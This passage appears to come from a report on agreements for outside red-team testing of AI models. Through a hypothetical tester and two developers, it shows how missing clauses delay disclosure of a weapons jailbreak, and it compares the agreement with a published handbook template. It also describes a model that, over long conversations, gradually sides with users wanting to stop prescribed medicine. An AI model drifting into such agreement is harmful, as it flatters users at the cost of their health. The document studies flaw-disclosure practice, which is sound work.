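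### The same case with a clause missing

*Without clause 5, the case stalls on day 4.* Wren knows that Birch's model has the flaw, but Wren's non-disclosure agreement with Alder covers all findings, so it may not be free to tell Birch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the same uncertainty in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for weapons jailbreaks, where the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second developer. Wren can ask Alder for permission, but Alder has no deadline to answer and little reason to help a competitor.

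Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reports that many people who find flaws either don't report them or tell only one developer. The public summary wouldn't help Birch much because it leaves out the method. In the original case, Birch needed 66 days from Wren's first message to finish its fix. If Alder gave permission on day 50 and Birch then worked at the same pace, its model would stay vulnerable until day 116.

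*Without clause 9, the case stalls on day 47.* Alder insists that the failed retest reveals its filter's design, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it does. Alder can also argue that its review isn't over while the dispute lasts, which would hold up the whole report. Wren can drop the passage on the retest, sue, or publish it and risk a lawsuit. It would probably drop the passage, and readers would learn from the redaction statement only that something unfavourable was missing.

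OpenAI avoids this position when it reports other organisations' flaws. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it to go ahead with disclosure if there is a material disagreement about severity or patching. A tester working for OpenAI could reasonably ask for a similar right.

*Without clause 10, the case stalls on day 30.* Alder closes the accounts and argues that Wren's publication rights ended with the engagement. If Wren's non-disclosure agreement is a separate document with no end date, Wren would still have to keep quiet but would have lost the right to publish. It also couldn't check the broader filter, so its latest result would be the failed retest from day 21. Alder could announce that it had fixed the flaw, and Wren couldn't publicly confirm or dispute this. This is the most damaging of the three omissions because most of the other clauses still need to apply after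 day 30.

### A behavioural flaw with no fix

Under the full agreement, Wren finds another problem in Alder 3 on day 14. In long conversations, the model gradually comes to agree with users who want to stop taking prescribed medicine. This happens in 18 of 60 test conversations. Wren gives notice on day 15 and sends the evidence on day 16.

The reviewer consults a doctor and decides on day 21 that the finding is severe, because people could be seriously harmed, but that the details wouldn't help an attacker. Alder replies the next day that it has no specific fix and that retraining might take months. Under Transluce's disclosure policy, the finding would probably count as a behavioural flaw.

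| Clause | Weapons finding | Medicine finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Stop | Wren cuts off replies | Wren can collect whole conversations |
| 3. Severity test | Severe, and the details would help an attacker | Severe, but the details would not help an attacker |
| 5. Other affected parties | Wren warns Birch in confidence | Wren can warn other developers, who will soon be able to read the full report |
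| 6. Publication | Embargo until the fix passes a retest, or 60 days | No embargo |
| 8. Withholding | Reviewer withholds the method and outputs | Reviewer has no reason to withhold anything |

The other clauses work as before. Wren sends Alder a draft on day 22, Alder's ten working days end on day 36, and Wren publishes on day 37. The report on the medicine finding appears 13 days before the report on the weapons finding, although Wren discovered the medicine flaw two weeks later. The medicine report includes full test conversations, so doctors can see what to warn patients about and other developers can check their own models.

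Alder might complain about the bad publicity, but it had no fix to offer. Some behavioural flaws are harder to classify. For example, if the conversations amounted to a script for persuading a particular patient to stop treatment, the reviewer might withhold parts of them.

### A published template

*New Release* (esmurf, 2025) announces an AI red-team handbook for security testers and consultants that includes templates for statements of work and rules of engagement. The handbook's chapter *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* gives the example of a company that wants to test its customer-support chatbot for data leaks and other weaknesses before the public uses it, and the template suits that job well.

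The template is stricter than the Alder agreement about the first few hours. Testers must report a critical vulnerability within one hour and pause testing until the client advises them. That makes sense when a tester has broken into a server, but one hour may be too short to confirm a finding that appears in 6% of attempts. The template also requires at least two contacts on each side, which would be a good addition to Alder and Wren's agreement. But it doesn't limit how long the client can keep the test paused.

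After that, the client controls most of what happens. The disclosure rule in *Ethics, Legal, and Stakeholder Communication*, another chapter of the handbook, is "Never publicly discuss vulnerabilities until fixed, or until you have explicit permission". It has no time limit and doesn't specify who decides whether the client has fixed the flaw. If a flaw affects a third party, testers normally discuss disclosure with the client's legal or compliance team.

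| Question | Alder agreement | Handbook template |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides severity? | The reviewer | No rule |
| Who can tell a second developer? | Wren, without asking | Normally arranged with the client's lawyers |
| When can the tester publish? | After review, with an embargo of at most 60 days | After a fix, or with permission |
| What stays private after a fix? | Whatever the reviewer withholds | No rule |
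| Who settles disputes? | The arbiter | No rule |
| What happens to access at the end? | It stays open for retests | The client revokes it |

The template's rule is too loose for the weapons finding in one respect. Alder announced a fix on day 18, and if the announcement had counted as a fix under the rule, Wren could have published the whole attack while it still worked on Birch's model and, with slightly different prompts, on Alder's own. A separate confidentiality agreement might have prevented this, but such agreements can be too strict. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's reward programme for weapons jailbreaks may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent.

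The template's rules on evidence would also weaken Wren's position. Testers hand over their logs when the client asks, and after the engagement they destroy copies of sensitive data that they no longer need, in line with the client's requests and the law. Destroying customer records is sensible, but if Alder asked Wren to destroy its test results too, Alder would hold the only record of the failed retest.

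The template's rule could keep the medicine finding secret permanently. Alder has no fix, so Wren would need Alder's permission to warn patients, and Alder would have no deadline to answer.
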